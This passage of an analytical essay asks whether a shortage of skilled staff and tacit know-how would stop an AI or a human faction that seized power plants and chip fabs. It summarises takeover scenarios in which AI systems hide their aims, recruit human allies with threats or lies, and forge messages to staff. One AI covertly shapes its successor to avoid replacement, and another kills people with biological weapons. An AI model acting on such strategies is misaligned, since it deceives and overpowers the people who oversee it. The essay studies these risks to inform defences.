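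Governments choose what to seize, so history offers few of the hardest cases. The Suez Canal already had some Egyptian pilots when Nasser took it, and nobody has yet taken an advanced chip fab by force. Past seizures are the best guide to how a human faction that takes over a state would fare, because it would have much the same resources as Nasser or Chávez, but they are a poor guide to how an AI would fare with no people working for it.

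### Sudden killing of all humans

An AI that killed everyone would immediately have to do the work of every power plant operator, repair crew and data centre technician it depended on. It would have to meet all three standards of operation in turn, by keeping its electricity on for the first weeks, maintaining its equipment for years, and replacing its chips before they wore out. According to The Spectator, even Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

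*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI's robots and factories would first have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. Robots and factories on that scale would be hard to hide, and they would have no solar power if the AI built them underground. The size requirement is probably too strict, since an AI might survive at one well-prepared site with its own dam or reactor. But it would then have to relearn chipmaking with very few copies of itself and no one to ask.

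An AI that killed almost everyone would have access to little more tacit knowledge than one that killed everyone. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If 10,000 people had known how to service a certain machine, one of them would survive on average, and the AI would have to find that person and persuade them to work. Vermeer also describes a slower method of extinction, heating the planet with a few hundred million tonnes of extremely strong greenhouse gases. This would require working chemical plants, and unless robots could run them, the AI would depend on the people it was trying to kill.

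With the AI and robots of 2026, an AI that killed everyone would almost certainly stop running. Either a lack of tacit knowledge or a lack of physical labor would be enough to stop it. But it would stop too late to save anyone, so the obstacle protects people only from an AI that knows about it and wants to keep running.

### An AI ruling captive workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described on his blog, Cold Takes, how AIs no smarter than humans might defeat all of humanity. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then run it for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

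In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers, so the copies need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories and build weapons. They might recruit human allies with threats, lies or a promise of better treatment later. The allies could buy the property in their own names, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual.

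Before a takeover, the AIs need few industrial skills, because they can buy electricity, chips and machines from companies that don't know who the customer is. Tacit knowledge matters more afterwards, when the AIs have to keep those companies running. If Cotra's guess about today's AI systems still held then, the AIs would have to control tens of millions of workers, along with the farmers and doctors who kept those workers alive. They would also need at least one person with each rare skill.

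The plants would have to run for years, and the AI would eventually try to replace and expand them. Most of the knowledge would still exist, but some experts would have fled or died in the fighting, and others would do bad work that took months to discover. Missing knowledge would therefore be more likely to delay the AI than to stop it. The delay would be longest in chipmaking, where a single careless step can ruin most of the output.

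### A faction that holds a state

A faction that took over a government would inherit the existing staff, most of whom would probably stay for the pay. It would need the plants to run for years, but it might not need to replace or expand them itself, since it could buy machines and chips from any country still willing to sell. Gaps in tacit knowledge would then barely affect it. If the experts walked out, Venezuela and the American controllers suggest that the faction would recover much of the output within months but need years to rebuild the skill. Advanced fabs are the exception, because a foreign boycott could stop them even if every employee stayed.

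People can still defeat a ruler by refusing to cooperate. In Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society no longer wanted to cooperate. AI workers could remove that danger for a ruler, and their cost might not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 per hour of work, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But the estimate covers only the cost of the robot, and current robots can do very few of the jobs they would have to take over.

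### A faction that does not hold a state

A group that seized a power station or a fab while the government still controlled the country would need the site's crew, contractors and suppliers, and the government could keep the contractors and suppliers out. But the group might need the plant for only a few days or weeks if it wanted to force a concession or keep its data centre running until its allies won elsewhere. A plant in good condition can often run that long with part of its crew. Missing knowledge would barely affect a short seizure, but it would probably end a long one at any complicated plant unless soldiers ended it first.

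Islamic State came closest to an exception. From 2014 it held much of eastern Syria's oil, though no government recognised it as a state. It paid many local technicians to keep working and tried to recruit engineers from elsewhere. Output stayed far below the pre-war level, partly because of air strikes and worn equipment. Oil wells also tolerate mistakes much better than fabs do, and a group that controls territory can tax, police and hire like a small state.

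### Gradual voluntary handover

In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, events start with a voluntary handover and finish with everyone dead. By the end of 2027 an AI called Agent-5 is advising senior American officials. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's new weapons, set up special economic zones much like those in Kokotajlo's interview, where AI plans the factories and coaches well-paid workers through building them. By the end of that year the zones are making a million robots a month.

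Under the scenario's assumptions, a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't slow Agent-5 down. It converts existing factories with the government's support, so the staff have no reason to flee. It designs the new factories itself, so it doesn't have to work out how earlier staff ran them. It can also trade with the ordinary economy for what it can't yet make, and a few human industries still supply the robot economy in late 2029.

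AI 2027's schedule for mass-producing robots is harder to believe than its method, which is to convert car factories. Companies shipped about 3,700 humanoid robots a month in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint, so a million a month would be about 270 times as many. Carmakers build roughly seven million vehicles a month, which suggests that a converted car industry would have the capacity. But AI 2027 compares the conversion to the Second World War, when conversion could be slow. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and took about three years to reach its target of one bomber an hour, even though Ford was among the world's best mass producers and another company had already designed the aircraft. A superintelligent manager would presumably be faster, but nobody knows by how much.

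On a slower schedule, tacit knowledge would affect how fast owners could automate but have little effect on who ended up in control. The plants would still eventually have to meet all three standards, but the AI would have no deadline for learning, and experienced staff could correct its mistakes while it learned.

| Scenario | Staff the seizer needs | Standard the plants must meet | Effect of missing knowledge |
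|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden killing of all humans | None are left, so AI and robots must do everything | All three, starting with electricity on the first day | Prevents the AI from lasting, with 2026 technology |
| AI ruling captive workers | Perhaps tens of millions today, including people with every rare skill | Years of maintenance, then replacement and expansion | Delays it |
| Faction that holds a state | The existing staff, plus foreign suppliers | Years of maintenance | Barely affects it if the staff stay, delays it if they leave |
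| Faction that does not | The site's crew, contractors and suppliers | Often only days or weeks | Barely affects a short seizure, prevents most long ones |
| Gradual voluntary handover | The existing staff, until AI has learned their work | All three, at the owners' pace | Slows automation but barely affects who ends up in control |

### Waiting until people are unnecessary

An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive for now, but that doesn't give it a reason to leave them in charge or to spare them later. The reader who accused AI Impacts of overstating the AI's difficulties agreed that it would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many.

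In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly seize power in December 2027, but people might still manage to "pull the plug", so it keeps giving good advice and gathering influence. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. People stay alive after that because they are useful, but they don't regain control. Agent-5's successor releases biological weapons about two and a half years later, in mid-2030, when people are merely in the way.

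*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Waiting would also make the takeover easier. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects every country to depend on an automated army by the time people only hinder the production of chips and power, which would make taking over trivial.

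A powerful AI might keep people alive indefinitely if they stayed useful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* points out that humans could wipe out bees to avoid being stung, but protect them because they pollinate crops. People would lose that reason to protect bees if they found a cheaper way to pollinate, and an AI would likewise lose its reason to protect people if it could replace their work. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI with full power would drive people extinct simply by expanding its industry, unless it had some motive to keep them alive.

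Waiting is risky for the AI as well. Researchers might discover its aims, a rival AI might act first, or its owners might replace it with a newer model. Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, avoids the last risk by secretly designing its replacement to serve Agent-4's goals. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. A real AI that expected its owners to retire it within a year, and had no way to influence its successor, might act before it could look after itself, so dependence would do little to deter it. But it would have to start gathering power supplies, robots or human helpers quickly, and Planned Obsolescence suggests that people could watch for signs of this.

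### Threatening a plant instead of running it

An attacker can profit from a plant it doesn't know how to run. In May 2021, criminals who could not have operated a pipeline broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days to contain the attack and paid the criminals about $4.4 million.

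Destroying a plant usually takes even less skill. Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait in 1991 set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and firefighters didn't put out the last one until November. Subtle damage is harder. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings, required detailed knowledge of the plant it targeted.

A threat to destroy a plant works only while somebody else needs the plant, and a seizer who carries it out has nothing left to bargain with. An AI that shares the public grid would also be threatening its own electricity supply, so the tactic suits a human faction, or an AI with its own power, better than an ordinary AI in a data centre. Threats can also give a seizer time to learn. If a government would rather lose control of a fab for a year than see its lithography machines smashed, the faction inside has a year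 to practise running it. Karnofsky expects an AI headquarters to benefit in the same way, because once it could do enough damage, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they already hesitate to attack many small countries.

### When staff can refuse

Indispensable staff have power only if they know what they are refusing and can act together. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that military coups depend on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few of them want to fight their own side, so they join whoever seems to be winning. That is why plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army could defeat the rest this way, even if most soldiers preferred the old government, because it would be dangerous for them to ask each other which side they preferred.

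Suppose all 100 operators at a hypothetical power station want to stop work, but each will do so only if she expects at least 30 others to join her, because guards can punish three people more easily than 30. If they can't safely talk, all 100 may stay at their posts, although a single announcement that everybody trusted would get them all to leave. An employer organised the Suez pilots and a government paid the Ruhr's workers, but these operators might have no such help. An AI that controlled the telephone network could block the announcement, or send each operator a forged message saying that the others had agreed to work.

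A small group of irreplaceable experts would reach an agreement more easily than a large one, but it would also be easier to guard, bribe or threaten. As AI needs fewer people, the advantage probably moves to the captor, who can watch 40 people far more closely than 40 million.

In a gradual handover, nobody announces a seizure, so staff may never see a moment to refuse. The essay *Takeover Not Required*, which MIRI published as its author's own view, argues that people can act together against a dangerous system only if they share the belief that it is dangerous, and that organised opposition to a remedy tends to appear when it would kill people and cost billions of dollars. The blackout of 2003 may have killed up to 90 people, and the Texas grid failure of 2021 killed about 700. Grid workers considering cutting off an AI's electricity would know that they might cause similar deaths, perhaps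 in their own towns. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was more hopeful, because nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, whereas a civil war has supporters on each side, but conceded that humanity has an imperfect record of solving global problems together.

### Counting people and practising without AI

Counting the people that AI production needs, as Cotra proposed in her debate with Lee, would make much of this argument measurable. She suggested starting with how automated TSMC and the power stations are today, then working through every other step. A falling total would give some warning, but the total alone could mislead because it would hide any shortage of people with rare skills. A useful count would record how many people can do each essential job, where they live, and how long the job can go undone.

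Companies regard much of the information about who holds this tacit knowledge as secret, and anyone planning a seizure could use a detailed list to decide whom to capture. Publishing the totals and restricting the details would be safer. The count of these workers would also become less reliable when it mattered most. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them.

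Keeping people able to run plants without AI would help mainly against a gradual handover. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations and restored power to everyone by hand within about six hours. They could do this because they still knew how to work without their computers.

A regulator could require every power station to run for 72 hours a year with its AI switched off. That is 0.8% of the year, so even if output fell by a tenth during the test, the station would lose less than 0.1% of its annual production. The larger cost would be employing enough skilled people all year to do work that AI normally does. A company that skipped this would have lower costs than its rivals, so the rule would have to apply to every company. The test would not show that people could still overhaul a turbine, so owners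 would also have to reserve some overhauls for human crews and accept that they might take longer and make more mistakes.

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups. If power stations used different models, one disloyal model could not take over all of them. But what one company's model learned about repairs would be less likely to reach its rivals' models, so the stations' owners would lose some of the benefit of automation. A rule against helping with coups could also require an AI to refuse to replace staff who had walked out in protest at a coup. The rule's designers would have to decide how the AI should tell that protest from an ordinary strike, and whether it should keep a hospital's electricity on in either case.

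### Whether to record know-how

Good records protect a country when experts retire, fall ill or die in a war. The United States would probably have relearned how to make Fogbank much sooner if it had kept good records. But a complete set of interviews, videos and repair notes is also what an AI would need to replace the people who made them, so each improvement in the records could make the staff less necessary.

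Deliberately leaving know-how unwritten would be a poor defence against an AI takeover. Industry would lose some of that know-how every year as workers retired, to guard against a takeover that may never happen. Companies are already filming their workers to train robots, so AI would gain the know-how anyway unless governments stopped the filming. If AI gets better at learning by trial and error, unwritten know-how will also protect people for less time.

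Employers could train more people instead of writing more down. If each specialist taught two apprentices, a plant could keep running after she retired without creating a file that an AI could copy. However, this would make a takeover easier for a human faction, which would have more people to choose from when some refused to work. Paper records in a locked room would also be out of reach of an AI that had only a network connection, but a faction that held the building could read them.

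The best balance between preserving knowledge and withholding it from AI probably differs between plants. If nobody remembered how to cool a reactor, treat water or restart a grid, many people could die within days, so operators should record that knowledge fully and practise using it. People could live for years without new advanced chips, but an AI population that couldn't replace its hardware would eventually shrink. The case for keeping detailed process knowledge out of AI training is therefore strongest for fabs and the companies that make their machines. Chipmakers would lose some of the yield and speed that AI could bring them. They would also remain dependent on their engineers, so an earthquake in Taiwan that killed a few hundred of them could set the whole industry back. TSMC and ASML already keep their methods from competitors, but they have strong commercial reasons to share them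 with their own AI systems, and if only one government forbade this, companies abroad would gain an advantage.
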